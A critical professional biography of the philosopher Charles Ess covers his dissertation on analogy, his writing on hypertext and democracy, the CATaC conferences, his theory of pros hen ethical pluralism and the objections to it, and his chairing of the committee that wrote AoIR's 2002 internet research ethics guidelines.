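# Charles Ess: A Professional Biography

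## Training in philosophy and the years at Drury University

Charles Ess (born 1951) is an American philosopher who works on digital media ethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with issues such as privacy and copying on computers, phones and networks. He is professor emeritus at the Department of Media and Communication of the University of Oslo. The University of Zurich's short profile *Charles Ess* describes his work as combining philosophy, computing, applied ethics, comparative religion and media studies. Before moving to Europe, he taught philosophy and religion at Drury University, a small private university in Springfield, Missouri.

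Ess wrote his doctorate on Kant, but his standing in internet research comes from his later work. He co-founded CATaC, a conference series on culture and communication technology, and chaired the committee that wrote the first ethics guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international scholarly society. He also wrote *Digital Media Ethics* (2009). CIRCA's *Charles Ess*, from a research group at the University of Alberta, repeats the description of the book as the first textbook on its subject. In much of this work he drew on a theory of analogy and an old account of practical judgment, both from his training as a philosopher. The evidence for that connection comes mostly from Ess himself, writing decades later.

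### Education and the dissertation on analogy

Ess earned his first degree at Texas Christian University, majoring in philosophy (with honors) and German, and then a master's degree and a PhD in philosophy at Pennsylvania State University. According to IGI Global's *Charles Ess*, an author profile from one of his publishers, he did further doctoral research at the University of Zurich as a *Bundesstipendiat* (Swiss federal scholarship holder).

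He finished the dissertation, *Analogy in the critical works: Kant's transcendental philosophy as analectical thought*, in 1983. "Analectical" is a rare word that here seems to mean "proceeding by analogy". The dissertation addresses a problem much older than Kant. People learn words like "good" or "cause" from things they can observe, and philosophers then apply them to things nobody can observe. If "good" means exactly the same thing for God as for a neighbour, then God's goodness differs from the neighbour's only in degree, but if it means something entirely different, we learn nothing about God by using the word.

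Aristotle had already described a way between the two. Some words are univocal, meaning that they always have the same sense. Others are equivocal, such as "bat", which names both an animal and an unrelated piece of sports equipment. "Healthy" fits neither description. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, while an appetite is healthy because it reflects the good state of a body. (The apple and the appetite are Ess's illustrations; Aristotle speaks more generally of what preserves, produces, indicates or receives health.) These properties are different and not interchangeable, but both uses of the word refer to a single thing, health. Aristotle called this *pros hen*, "towards one". He applied the idea to "being", arguing that things "are" in many senses, all of which relate to one central sense.

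A second kind of analogy compares relations. Aristotle used it to explain what he called the underlying nature, the stuff that persists when one thing changes into another. We never see this stuff without some form, so he explained it by a proportion, saying that it stands to a finished thing as bronze stands to a statue or wood to a bed. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, needed analogy to speak about God. Kant needed it for noumena, things as they are in themselves rather than as they appear to us. His best-known example is also about God. The happiness of children is to the love of their parents as the welfare of humankind is to some unknown *x* in God, which we call love. The proportion describes how God is related to the world but leaves *x* itself unknown.

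Duns Scotus, writing soon after Aquinas, objected that unless at least one concept applies to God and creatures in exactly the same sense, no argument can run from one to the other. A defender of analogy has to hold that two uses of a term can be connected closely enough by their relation to a shared point, even if they have no content in common. Ess took that side, and he later extended the idea from metaphysics to disagreements between cultures in a theory he named *pros hen* pluralism. He was still citing his dissertation for the point about Aquinas and Kant in 2020, which shows continuity in his work but not that he foresaw this use of the idea in 1983.

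### Posts at Drury

No published biography gives the year Ess started at Drury. He was Professor of Philosophy and Religion there by 1996, thirteen years after his doctorate, when the school was still called Drury College. In 1999, the author note to Sudweeks and Ess's *Introduction* to a special issue of *Javnost – The Public* listed him as professor and chair of the department. By December 2002 he was director of Drury's Interdisciplinary Studies Center, and he used that title when he signed AoIR's (2002) announcement that its members had approved the ethics guidelines.

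Ess's highest title at Drury, Distinguished Research Professor in Interdisciplinary Studies, is the hardest to date. It appears alongside Professor of Philosophy and Religion in an undated IGI Global profile. The newest books listed there are from 2007, so the profile probably describes him at about that time. He went to Aarhus University in Denmark in 2009 but kept his affiliation with Drury at first, since he listed both universities in an undated text on information ethics. A speaker's biography from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (2012) describes him as professor emeritus at Drury in November 2012, so he must have retired from Drury between 2009 and then.

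The same two biographies mention awards for teaching and for scholarship, but neither names an award or gives a year.

His fields in these years were broad even for a small department, where one person often has to cover many subjects. They included comparative philosophy of East and West, the history of philosophy, applied ethics and feminist biblical studies. He also worked in discourse ethics, which led him to computers.

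### Hypertext, Habermas and democracy

Computer-mediated communication (CMC) is communication between people through networked computers. In the 1990s the term covered email, newsgroups, chat and the early web. Personal computers had taken CMC beyond a small circle of professionals in the 1980s, and falling prices and the opening of the internet then spread it much further. The form that most excited literary scholars was hypertext, which consists of linked blocks of text through which each reader chooses a path. Hypertext and the web seemed democratic to many people because readers took over some of the author's power and anyone could publish without an editor's approval.

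Ess took up this hope in "The Political Computer: Hypertext, Democracy, and Habermas", a chapter in *Hyper/Text/Theory*, which the literary scholar George Landow edited for Johns Hopkins University Press. Citations usually date the book to 1994, but Cyberartsweb, a website on hypertext, gives January 1995. The chapter opens the book's section on the politics of hypertext. It questions the belief that hypertext, especially on computer networks, "may lead to a democratization of society", a line quoted in an essay in Georgetown University's *Analysis of President '96*. The essay lists Landow and the media theorist Mark Poster among those who held this belief.

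Judging such a claim requires a theory of democracy, and Ess took his from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a 1962 book, Habermas described a "public sphere" that emerged in eighteenth-century coffee houses, salons and newspapers, where private people argued about public affairs and the better argument was supposed to count for more than rank. On his account, commercial mass media later turned much of that public into an audience. He later set out the conditions of a fair discussion, in which anyone able to speak may take part, question any assertion, introduce a new one, or voice their own needs and wishes, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them. The central idea of his discourse ethics is that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in such a discussion.

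Hypertext links and cheap publishing help meet the first condition of this demanding standard, since they let more people join the discussion, but by themselves they do little to meet the others. Millions of people may post on a network and most of them still get no reply, or a few may shout down the rest. For Habermas, access alone could not be enough. The Georgetown essay ran into the same difficulty with *President '96*, an online simulation of an American election with invented candidates modelled on Bill Clinton, Bob Dole and others. Its author wondered whether quicker access to information already makes a society more democratic, or whether citizens have to take a larger part in decisions.

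Feminist critics of Habermas such as Nancy Fraser pointed out that the historical public sphere excluded women and workers, and that people with less standing can lose a debate even when its rules treat everyone alike. Ess took this criticism into account. The ideal of deliberative democracy that he later traced back to these years drew on feminist thought as well as on Habermas.

In 1996 he edited a volume on such questions, *Philosophical Perspectives on Computer-Mediated Communication*. The publisher, SUNY Press, describes essays on privacy, critical thinking and literacy, democratization, gender and religion. Landow praised it on the publisher's page, but this is weak evidence of its reception because he had published Ess only a little earlier. The book mattered because there was little else like it, which also meant that a philosopher at a small college could enter the field early. In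 a review of *Socrates in the Labyrinth*, David Kolb's philosophical work in hypertext form, Ess remarked that most thinking about hypertext came from literary and communication theory and that philosophers had written relatively little.

Evidence on the democratic hope began to arrive soon afterwards, and it was mixed. In 1999 Sudweeks and Ess, introducing a set of papers from the first CATaC conference, warned that CMC gives more power to those who already have it, namely the people with access. They noted that all of Africa had fewer telephone lines than Tokyo. But one of the papers, by Michael Dahan, gave more hopeful evidence from Israel, where a long-standing concern with national security had made censorship widely acceptable. During the Gulf War, chat channels and newsgroups carried uncensored reports of missile strikes. In March 1995 somebody posted the name and address of the new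 head of the General Security Service, normally a state secret. Sudweeks and Ess thought the case seemed to confirm that CMC is a democratizing technology, at least where other changes push in the same direction, as economic liberalization and the peace process did in Israel. That is a fair reading of Dahan's material, but the incidents are all leaks. They show that a network makes secrets hard to keep, not that it produces the kind of discussion Habermas had in mind.

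Ess's own writing also became less enthusiastic. Reviewing a book by the philosopher Albert Borgmann in *Borgmann and the Borg*, he wrote that the talk of "liberation in cyberspace" from the 1980s and early-to-mid-1990s had given way to something much more sober. He credited this change to theoretical criticism and a growing body of research in which the more extravagant claims had not held up. His own chapter on hypertext dates from the end of that enthusiastic period. By 2018 he counted the Arab Winter, the repression and war that followed the uprisings of 2011, among the developments that had challenged the early hopes, along with the worldwide dominance of a few online platforms. He did not give up those hopes, and concluded that resistance in the name of democracy was still not futile.

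### The ethical theories he works with

Discourse ethics is a theory about how people should settle on norms together. For particular problems, such as whether a state may read its citizens' email, Ess uses more familiar theories. Ess (2017) briefly defines these theories in *Digital Media Ethics*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as his textbook.

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone in a community and prefer whatever yields the most pleasure and the least pain overall. Jeremy Bentham counted physical pleasures, and John Stuart Mill added intellectual ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, defenders of mass surveillance in the United States used this reasoning to argue that security for the whole nation justified intruding on privacy. The weakness of summing pleasure and pain this way is that a large enough gain for the many can justify terrible harm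 to a few.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, rules out that trade-off. Its modern form comes from Kant, who held that human beings are autonomous in the literal sense that they can give themselves their own moral law. Coercing people into serving my purposes destroys that capacity in them, so I must always treat others as ends in themselves and never only as means. Rights follow from this, and they hold even when ignoring them would be cheaper or safer. On this view, a government may not violate its citizens' privacy to increase security, however large the gain. Ess thinks that utilitarian reasoning prevails in the English-speaking countries and duty-based reasoning in continental Europe and Scandinavia. This is a rough generalization about whole populations, but it matches a real difference between American and European privacy law.

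Virtue ethics starts from a different question, what a person needs in order to live well. Its answer is the virtues, capacities that people acquire by practice, much as they learn an instrument. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, on whom Ess often relies, identifies patience, empathy and perseverance as virtues that long friendships and serious conversation require. A virtue ethicist would ask how surveillance shapes the character of the people who live under it. Ess finds this approach in Aristotle, in Confucian and Buddhist thought and in many indigenous traditions, and he favours it for media that cross borders partly because it is so widespread. He also finds it in Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics and was among the first to write about the ethics of computing, in the early 1950s. Ess thinks virtue ethics often supports conclusions about rights and fills gaps in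 a utilitarian analysis, and he does not want it to replace the other two theories.

Aristotle's answer to conflicts between ethical theories, or between two rules within one theory, was *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the trained capacity to judge what is right in a particular case where no rule settles it. Ess explains it with a distinction that goes back to Kant. In determinative judgment, we start with a rule and apply it to a case. In reflective judgment, we start with the details of the case and work out which rules bear on it and how much weight each deserves. This ability comes from long experience rather than a manual, and part of it stays tacit, like a craftsman's knowledge. Ess's favourite image is Plato's ship's pilot, the *cybernetes*, who knows from experience what the ship can do and corrects the course after an error. Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the same Greek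 root.

*Phronesis* also has a part in the theory of analogy. There is no formula for deciding whether two uses of a word, or two customs, point towards the same thing. Someone has to judge, and Ess accepts that people will often disagree and that any of them may be wrong.

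## The CATaC conferences and the theory of ethical pluralism

Ess had judged the democratic hopes for CMC by Habermas's conditions for a fair discussion, which apply to everyone. A conference in Oslo on technology and democracy, his first trip to Europe in twenty years, made him wonder whether CMC was the same everywhere. His Norwegian colleagues described uses of the internet that he did not recognise from the United States. Young Norwegians, for example, were far more active online than young Americans. Ess attributed this to the long dark winters and, as he learned more, to Norwegian shyness and fear of conflict. He called the experience culture shock and traced the CATaC conferences to it. This story comes from his own account, published about twenty years later.

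At the time, American writers about the internet mostly treated technologies as neutral tools. Optimists such as Nicholas Negroponte and Bill Gates expected an "electronic global village". The political scientist Benjamin Barber predicted a struggle between "McWorld", a uniform consumer culture conducted in English, and "Jihad", his name for local movements that turn to violence to preserve their identity. Ess later called this use of the word "Jihad" misleading and offensive to Muslims. He suspected that designers were building the values of their own culture into the technology, where users would not notice them. To find out, he needed evidence from many countries, which a philosopher could not collect alone.

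### Ten conferences

He organised the project with Fay Sudweeks, of Murdoch University in Perth, Australia. Their first call for papers, dated 20 May 1997, survives in a posting to the Humanist Discussion Group, an email list for humanities scholars who worked with computers (*Cultural Attitudes*, 1997). In it, they asked how cultural attitudes shape how people implement and use CMC. Ess guest-edited a special issue of the *Electronic Journal of Communication*, while Sudweeks co-chaired the conference and received its papers. She also edited proceedings with him for many years, and Ess credits her with drawing the series' attention to Aboriginal communities.

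The first meeting took place at the Science Museum in London from 1 to 3 August 1998. (The header of the conference website, *Cultural Attitudes Towards Technology and Communication*, has "13 August" because a dash is missing.) The CATaC'98 proceedings cover NGOs in Uganda, the language groups of Switzerland and pictures that people typed on chat channels, among other subjects. CIRCA's *Conference on Cultural Attitudes Towards Technology and Communication (CATaC)* reproduces Ess's overview, in which he questioned the assumptions of the global village's supporters: that communication is enough to produce understanding and democracy, that people who receive the infrastructure will also adopt democratic values, and that a common humanity comes across more or less intact through a network. Ess acknowledged that the programme had nothing from China, the Islamic countries or any French-speaking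 nation except Switzerland.

The conference then met every two years, in Fremantle near Perth (2000), Montreal (2002), Karlstad in Sweden (2004), Tartu in Estonia (2006), Nîmes (2008), Vancouver (2010), Aarhus (2012), Oslo (2014) and London again (2016). Ess was working at the host university in both Aarhus and Oslo.

Ess edited *Culture, Technology, Communication: Towards an Intercultural Global Village* (2001), a book based largely on the first conference, and papers from the series filled special issues of several journals. Ess (2003), in *CATaC conference publication*, announced one issue with "Computer-Mediated Colonization" in its title and mentioned another on the Middle East, a region the first programme had barely covered. By the eighth meeting, the topics had changed with the technology. Strano, Hrachovec and colleagues (2012), in *Cultural Attitudes towards Technology and Communication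 2012*, collected papers on social media, online visibility and robots, and one keynote speaker, Rasha Abdulla, had given an eyewitness account of social media in the Egyptian revolution.

In 2014 the organisers changed the name to "Culture, Technology, Communication" but kept the initials. They explained in the University of Oslo's announcement that many other conferences and journals now covered the questions they had started with. They planned a Festschrift for the old series and a search for new directions.

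### Studies from the field

The early papers gave Ess the evidence he was looking for, though it did not all support the same conclusion. In *Culture and participation in the development of CMC*, Turk and Trees (1998) reported on a cultural heritage system they were developing with an indigenous community in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples have rules about who may hold which knowledge, and they avoid speaking the names of the dead. Western designers tend to favour openness and equal access, but a database designed that way lets every user search every record, including those that name the dead and those that only some members of the community should see.

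Even the word "culture" was a problem, because social scientists usually use it to mean norms and beliefs that can be written down, whereas for these peoples culture lies above all in the land and in the meanings that connect its places. Turk and Trees recommended that users take a large part in the design. Because their system was unfinished, they could show that two sets of requirements conflicted but not that users' participation would reconcile them.

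Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, was much less worried. In *Global Culture, Local Cultures, and the Internet: The Thai Example*, he examined two threads from soc.culture.thai, a public Usenet discussion group, to see whether the internet makes local cultures more alike. In one, people criticised Thailand's government and political leaders. In the other, they argued about whether Thai should be a language of the group, or even its only language. He found that users kept their existing cultural boundaries online. The cosmopolitan culture they shared with people elsewhere was just substantial enough for communication.

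He described this culture using the political theorist Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" and "thin" morality. A thick morality is tied to a community's history and way of life, while a thin one consists of general ideas, such as justice, that strangers can recognise in each other. Two threads are a small sample, and people who join a group about Thai culture probably care more than most about keeping it. But the study gave Ess his first model of how cultures could share something without becoming the same.

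Kiribati, a Pacific republic whose people live mainly from fishing, had hardly gone online at all. In *Outside the net*, first presented at the Fremantle meeting in 2000, Sofield (2006) suggested that this was due to a conservative culture and a paternalistic form of government that reflected Micronesian values. Ess, who wrongly placed the Kiribati people in the Solomon Islands, wrote that they had rejected internet access because Western designers' basic ideas about knowledge and reality conflicted with their own. But a government doing little to bring in a technology is different from a people refusing it, so Sofield's case supports Ess's view less strongly than Ess thought.

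### Computer-mediated colonization

By 2002 Ess had noticed in such studies that the further people were from the cultural centres of North America, the more sharply they tended to clash with the technology. Researchers had found differences by gender and ethnicity within the United States and between language groups in Switzerland. They reported stronger conflicts in the Middle East and Asia, and the strongest among indigenous peoples in countries such as Malaysia, the Philippines and South Africa.

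Ess called the problem "computer-mediated colonization", a play on "computer-mediated communication". He meant that one culture can impose its values on another through the design of communication technology. When a colonial government bans a language, the imposition is obvious. A designer who assumes that information should be open to all may not intend to impose anything, but people who adopt the program have to work with that assumption whether they share it or not. Ess thought that this kind of imposition was more effective than an open one because it was hidden.

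The Pilbara case shows that the mechanism is possible. The evidence for a wider pattern is weaker because it comes from separate studies with different methods, and nobody measured the conflicts on a common scale. The conferences also invited findings of conflict, so researchers who had found none had less reason to submit a paper. Sudweeks (2000), in *Cultural Attitudes towards Technology and Communication Conference*, advertised the Fremantle meeting under the title "Cultural Collisions and Creative Interferences" and already treated it as established that CMC technologies are not culturally neutral.

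Even so, some of the best evidence against a simple version of the idea came from the same conferences. Deborah Wheeler studied young internet users in Kuwait, where a taboo kept unmarried men and women from talking without a chaperone. They talked at length in chatrooms, where they had privacy and anonymity, and some went on to marry for love instead of accepting an arranged match. But they rejected pornography and much of Western consumerism. James Piecowye reached a similar conclusion in *Habitus in transition?* (2003), based on a small survey of women students in the United Arab Emirates, though he called the results preliminary.

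These users picked what they wanted, so the values in the design did not determine the outcome. Ess accepted this and cited the studies as examples of peaceful resistance to colonization. That description fits the rejection of pornography better than it fits the chatrooms, where young people were resisting a rule of their own society. Some of their parents might have called the result colonization. The idea of one culture colonizing another cannot settle that disagreement, because it doesn't specify who may speak for a culture when its members disagree.

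### Between relativism and monism

Ess (2021) rejects ethical relativism, the view that each culture is right by its own standards, even though it may seem to follow from the idea that designers should not impose their values on others. *2021 Summer Issue Special*, his introduction to a journal issue on his theory, explains why. A consistent relativist has to tolerate every practice, including the imperialism and racism that made relativism attractive. Ess also finds the position contradictory because its defenders demand tolerance from everyone while denying that any norm holds for everyone. And if people from two cultures have no standard in common, they cannot settle a conflict by argument, which may leave only force.

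Ethical monism is the view that one set of norms is right for everyone. Monists usually assume that these norms are their own and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken or wicked. Ess connects this attitude with both sides of Barber's struggle, the people who impose a global culture and the people who fight it in the name of their own truth. The choice between the two positions became more pressing as the web spread. Ess's *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics* cites 2007 figures in which Asians made up 35.8% of web users and North Americans only 20.9%.

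The American philosopher John Rawls had proposed that people with deep disagreements could live under common rules through an "overlapping consensus", in which they accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, may both defend freedom of religion, one because faith must be free and the other because religion is not the state's concern. Ess objected that cultures may be too far apart to find such common ground, and that people who expect to find it may come to regard those outside it as less than reasonable, or even less than human. He also thought that such a consensus often led to grudging coexistence, with neighbours leaving each other alone. This last objection is unfair to Rawls, who contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides.

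Ess wanted a connection between cultures that did not require identical beliefs, and he found it in the *pros hen* structure he had studied for his dissertation. He published the full theory in 2006. To apply it to two practices that seem to conflict, one asks whether each makes sense as an interpretation or application of a norm that both cultures recognise. If so, both practices may be legitimate and neither culture has to adopt the other's. If one finds no such norm, the conflict remains. Judging whether two practices share a norm requires *phronesis*.

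The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *What Should We Share?* (2009), distinguished shared norms with different justifications from shared norms with different interpretations. In Rawls's overlapping consensus, people justify the same rule differently, whereas Ess allows the rules themselves to differ. This gives cultures more freedom but makes it harder to say what they share. If the norm has a definite content that both sides accept, they have common ground after all, but if it has none, they may share only a word. Ess has never fully answered this difficulty, which is much the same as one Duns Scotus raised about words for God.

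### The example of privacy

Privacy is Ess's main example. In Germany and the United States, it is chiefly an individual good and right, tied to a view of the self as a separate person who makes choices. Buddhists regard that self as an illusion that causes suffering and that people should try to overcome. In this view, individual privacy has little value, and wanting it may even seem shameful. Yet people in China and Thailand protect privacy, mainly that of the family or group.

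On Ess's account, a German and a Chinese critic can both be concerned with privacy but draw its boundary in different places, the German around the person and the Chinese critic around the family. If a website published the details of a family quarrel, both might object, the German because each member had lost control over facts about his or her life, and the Chinese critic because outsiders now knew what should have stayed in the family. If a mother read her son's messages, though, perhaps only the German would see a violation.

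The example works well up to this point, but a second Thai tradition complicates it. Hongladarom (2021) used this tradition to test the theory in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*. Thais traditionally granted more privacy to people with more power, so those of high status could do as they pleased unobserved while ordinary people had little protection. The difference goes beyond where the boundary of privacy is drawn, because one purpose of a right to privacy is to protect people from the powerful, and a privilege of rank leaves exposed those who most need that protection. Hongladarom concluded that the two conceptions may point towards two different ends.

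He tried to save the theory by reinterpreting its "one" as the social reality of a particular time, meaning the norms that most of the world now happens to share. He argued that Thai society is itself changing, and that the young people who protested in 2020 wanted it to be more equal. Where two societies still disagree about privacy, they can usually agree on something more general, such as that killing is wrong.

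Ess welcomed this revision, but it creates new problems. A shared belief that killing is wrong gives no guidance on how to treat personal data. And if the common norm is whatever prevails in the world today, a society that rejects it has simply failed to keep up, which comes close to the colonization Ess wanted to prevent. The protests support Hongladarom's denial that Western imposition explains the change in Thailand, but they cannot show that the prevailing norm would be right in a country where people did not want it.

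Rafael Capurro, who helped found the field of intercultural information ethics, had warned in 2009 that a *pros hen* strategy may oversimplify what look like convergences (quoted in *Culture Ethical System and Global Information Ethics*, 2017). He advised scholars to investigate the origins of each culture's claims or, failing that, to accept the limits of human reason. The two Thai traditions are a good argument for his advice, since the single label "privacy" covers both.

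### Objections and replies

The political theorist Kei Hiruta responded to Ess's theory in the same 2006 journal issue that published it. He proposed that Ess distinguish diversity among cultures, such as the differences between a Thai family and a German one, from diversity among ethical theories, such as the dispute between utilitarian and duty-based approaches to privacy law. Ess later adopted this distinction. Hiruta also doubted the social science behind Ess's claim that the world needs pluralism, though he found the case that pluralism is desirable more persuasive. His doubt was justified, because the CATaC studies document cultural conflicts over technology but do not test whether pluralism would prevent them. Hiruta supported Ess's call for dialogue and Socratic education but warned against too much optimism about what they can achieve.

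Wong raised the most serious moral objections when he and Ess opened a symposium in Oxford in December 2019. He argued that people can use the theory to excuse clear evils, and that it tolerates too wide a range of views about what is good. He also argued that it cannot resolve conflicts, because sooner or later we have to take a stand against things like racism, genocide or violence against women.

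Ess answered the worry about excuses by saying that people can misuse any ethical doctrine. His example was just war theory, which permits some civilian deaths as a side effect of attacking a military target, and which governments have cynically exploited to justify "collateral damage". This is true, but the comparison supports Wong, because just war theory forbids intentionally targeting civilians, and critics can use that condition to expose the abuse. Ess's theory has no equivalent condition, only *phronesis*, which he says can recognise and correct its own errors.

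He gave much the same answer to the charge of excessive tolerance, conceding that it might well be true and adding that people must cultivate good judgment. This reply fails because two people who disagree about whether a practice is an acceptable interpretation of a shared norm will each believe their own judgment is the wise one.

Rockwell Clancy's paper on China's social credit system shows how easily the search for a shared norm can succeed. As Ess summarises it, Clancy argued that Western and Chinese societies both aim at cooperation among large numbers of strangers. In the West, belief in a God who watches and punishes helped to build trust among strangers, while trust in China remained closer to family and local ties. A system that scores citizens' behaviour might do the same in China. Clancy stressed that he was explaining the system, not defending it. But almost any government, however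 harsh, could claim to promote large-scale cooperation, so a norm this general excludes very little.

Ess's reply to Wong's remaining objection is much better. He agreed that his theory cannot resolve every conflict and that we sometimes have to take a stand, even one that comes close to monism. He starts from human freedom and, like Kant, derives from it respect, equality and rights, including the right to disobey. He therefore called for pluralism about pluralism itself, treating it as one tool among several. This answers Wong but reduces the theory's role, because *pros hen* pluralism now applies only to disagreements within the limits set by basic rights.

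Other critics object that a theory built from Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant is itself Western. Ess first answered that an idea's origin does not make it imperialist, which is correct. He added that Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Islamic thinkers have held similar views, but this proves less, because a scholar who looks for counterparts to Aristotle in other traditions is likely to find them. After Ayesha Gautam and Deepa Singh proposed *Samvād*, an Indian practice of structured dialogue, as a better framework for exchange between cultures, Ess conceded in 2021 that they were right about the risk of remaining Western-centred and that the field needed forms of pluralism with non-Western roots. The theory has at least found serious readers outside the West. Besides Hongladarom, they include Baradaran Nikou, Mousavi and Alasti, who raise several problems in their Persian critique, *Global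 Information Ethics*, but think that further research could strengthen Ess's project.

One of the most awkward objections came from regular CATaC participants who recommended dropping the concept of culture altogether. Leah Macfadyen, who was among them, asked at the 2008 conference whether "national culture" was a red herring. People in one country differ by class, age, religion and much else, but national labels can make them look uniform and unchanging. As an example, Clancy later noted that in some important respects, people in China, Hong Kong and Singapore resemble people in Zimbabwe, Israel and Malaysia, respectively, more than they resemble each other.

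Ess replied that he uses "culture" only as a "can-opener", a term he borrowed from two other CATaC contributors for a rough concept that helps start the study of a subject before more precise ones replace it. This is a reasonable defence of the conferences, where researchers like Wheeler then described particular groups in detail. It is a less convincing defence of the theory of pluralism, whose main example still compares privacy in Germany and the United States with privacy in China and Thailand.

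## Writing research ethics guidelines for the Association of Internet Researchers

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) began work on guidelines for internet research ethics, the study of what researchers owe the people whose online words and behaviour they study, at its first conference in 2000. Ess chaired the committee while the CATaC conferences were collecting evidence of cultural differences. In the AoIR project, people from different cultures had to agree on a text that would suit researchers across disciplines and countries, so the guidelines were an early practical test of his pluralism.

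### Rules made for the laboratory

The research rules of the time came largely from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* traces them to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on humans. American regulators were also responding to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in African-American men for forty years while pretending to give them free health care. In 1979 a national commission named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, an ethics board checks the plan for a study, and researchers usually have to explain the study to participants, get their consent and keep their identities confidential.

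This system works only if it is clear who counts as a subject. American regulations cover people a researcher interacts with or collects identifiable private information about. Behaviour is private if a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it, so a sociologist can take notes in a public park without asking anyone. A chat room is harder to classify. Anyone may be able to enter, but the regulars may think of it as a conversation among friends, and the software may keep a copy of every word. The regulars may also live in several countries, each with its own research rules.

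Scholars disagreed about how much internet research counted as research on people. AoIR's *A(o)IR Ethics Working Group*, a web page setting out the committee's task, describes two extreme positions. Some argued that every analysis of online interaction involves human subjects, so researchers need consent for everything they collect. That would stop a historian from quoting an old web page whose author nobody can find. Others argued that a public post is separate from its author and free for anyone to use. A researcher could then print a stranger's account of her illness next to her name.

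### The committee and the vote

AoIR expected that any set of rules written at that point would fit only some of the research. It therefore asked the committee to state the values that researchers share and explain the issues, so that researchers could make their own informed choices. AoIR also asked the committee to study the existing codes of various disciplines and countries, keep ethics distinct from law, and recommend how AoIR could continue the work.

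Besides Ess, 21 people from 11 countries served on the ethics committee. They included the computer scientist Amy Bruckman, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who later became known for her theory of privacy, and Hongladarom, whose study of Thai newsgroups had given Ess his first model of pluralism. Eight of the 21 were based in the United States. Malaysia, Thailand and Japan had one member each, and Africa and Latin America had none.

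The committee presented a preliminary report at AoIR's conference in Minneapolis in October 2001. In *report on Internet research ethics*, posted to the Humanist Discussion Group, Ess (2001) explained that the members had reasoned by analogy, the subject of his dissertation. The traditional rules apply when an online setting closely resembles a familiar one, but researchers have to rethink them when it doesn't. The members agreed, for example, that a chat room open to everyone is like a public space, so researchers may observe people there without consent.

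That analogy is weaker than the committee thought. People in a park can see who is nearby, and their speech leaves no record, but an observer in a chat room can stay invisible and save everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now treats the park as a doubtful model for online research, because people can be visible without having consented to anything and may expect some privacy even in an open forum.

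The members disagreed on other cases, sometimes sharply. Ess denied that this led to relativism, because the members agreed on a broad range of both acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He thought it normal for people to argue about the cases in between. He said those cases required *phronesis*, and added that "Confucius would not disagree."

The finished guidelines, *Ethical Decision-Making and Internet Research*, give 27 November 2002 as their approval date. Voting closed at midnight that day, and Ess and AoIR's president, Steve Jones, announced the result on 13 December. The vote was unanimous, but the announcement doesn't give the number of voters. In it, AoIR described the document as the first "relatively complete" ethics statement for internet research. The qualification matters because the American Association for the Advancement of Science had already published a report on the subject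 in 1999.

Ess and Jones also listed the difficulties the committee had faced. It had to cover the social sciences and the humanities, bring together several ethical traditions, satisfy philosophers while remaining useful to people who had never studied ethics, and then win a vote. Ess (2002) forwarded the news to the Humanist list in *perhaps worthy of notice*. He suggested that the result showed people could use the new media for humane ends across cultural differences, "at least in small measure".

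### How the 2002 guidelines work

The committee wrote the guidelines mainly as a list of questions, with explanations, sample cases and further reading, and left the answers to the researcher. For example, someone studying mental illness who wants to quote messages from an online forum for people with depression would answer the questions for their own study.

She starts with the venue, asking whether anyone can read the forum or members need a password, whether the site has a privacy policy, and whether it tells members that it archives their messages. The committee's rule of thumb was that the more public a place is, and the more its users know this, the weaker the researcher's duty to protect their privacy. If this forum is open and a search engine indexes it, she has an initial reason to think she can quote from it.

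The next questions concern the people being studied. The committee distinguished between subjects, who are going about their lives, and authors, who write for the public and may want credit. A political blogger is an author. Someone who posts that she cannot go on is probably addressing the site's other members, even if outsiders can read the post, and she may be very young. As a rule of thumb, the more vulnerable people are, the stronger the duty to protect them, so these answers count against quoting her.

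The researcher has to decide when to ask for consent. The best time is normally before she collects anything, but a stranger who announces a study may disrupt the forum or silence the people who most need it. She might approach the moderators first, or study the discussion as a whole and later ask only the members she wants to quote. Changing their usernames does little to protect them if a reader can find the original post by searching for the quotation, so a paraphrase may be safer. She also has to find out where the members live and what the laws and research traditions of those countries require.

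Two careful researchers could answer these questions and choose different plans. One might paraphrase messages without seeking consent, while the other might ask every person she quotes. The committee accepted that. But the questions do rule out some choices, since it would be hard for either researcher to justify printing the messages word for word with the usernames attached.

### One norm and two sets of rules

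An early version of Ess's *pros hen* pluralism entered the guidelines through the last of these questions, about national traditions. His first example came from committee member Dag Elgesem of Norway, who told the others that his country restricted recording people in public places much more tightly than the United States did. Ess argued that the two sets of rules had the same basis, because both gave priority to the expectations of the people being recorded. Americans on a street may expect that someone could film them, while Norwegians may expect that others will see them but not record them.

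This is a better example than his comparison of German and Chinese privacy, because the shared norm is specific enough to guide someone. An American who wants to film in Oslo should follow the Norwegian rule, since the people in the film will be Norwegians with Norwegian expectations. But expectations partly depend on the rules. If a country lets everyone record everyone for long enough, people will stop expecting anything else, and a norm based on their expectations will no longer protect them.

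Ess's second example was privacy law. The legal scholar Joel Reidenberg had argued in 2000 that American and European law were converging on the same "First Principles" of data protection but carried them out differently, with the United States relying mainly on markets and Europe on legally protected rights. The philosopher Diane Michelfelder traced both systems to a common idea of human rights, which she found in the European human rights convention of 1950 and in the US Constitution. Ess saw the difference between the two systems as another case of his usual contrast between utilitarian and duty-based reasoning.

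Michelfelder's argument for a common root is weaker on the American side, because the Constitution never mentions privacy by name and mainly restrains the government, whereas much of the transatlantic dispute was about companies. Reidenberg's version is stronger, but if both sides accept a list of definite principles, they have the kind of common ground that Ess criticised Rawls for requiring. Ess has acknowledged that both examples stay within the West, and he regards them as early steps towards the comparisons between East and West that he published later.

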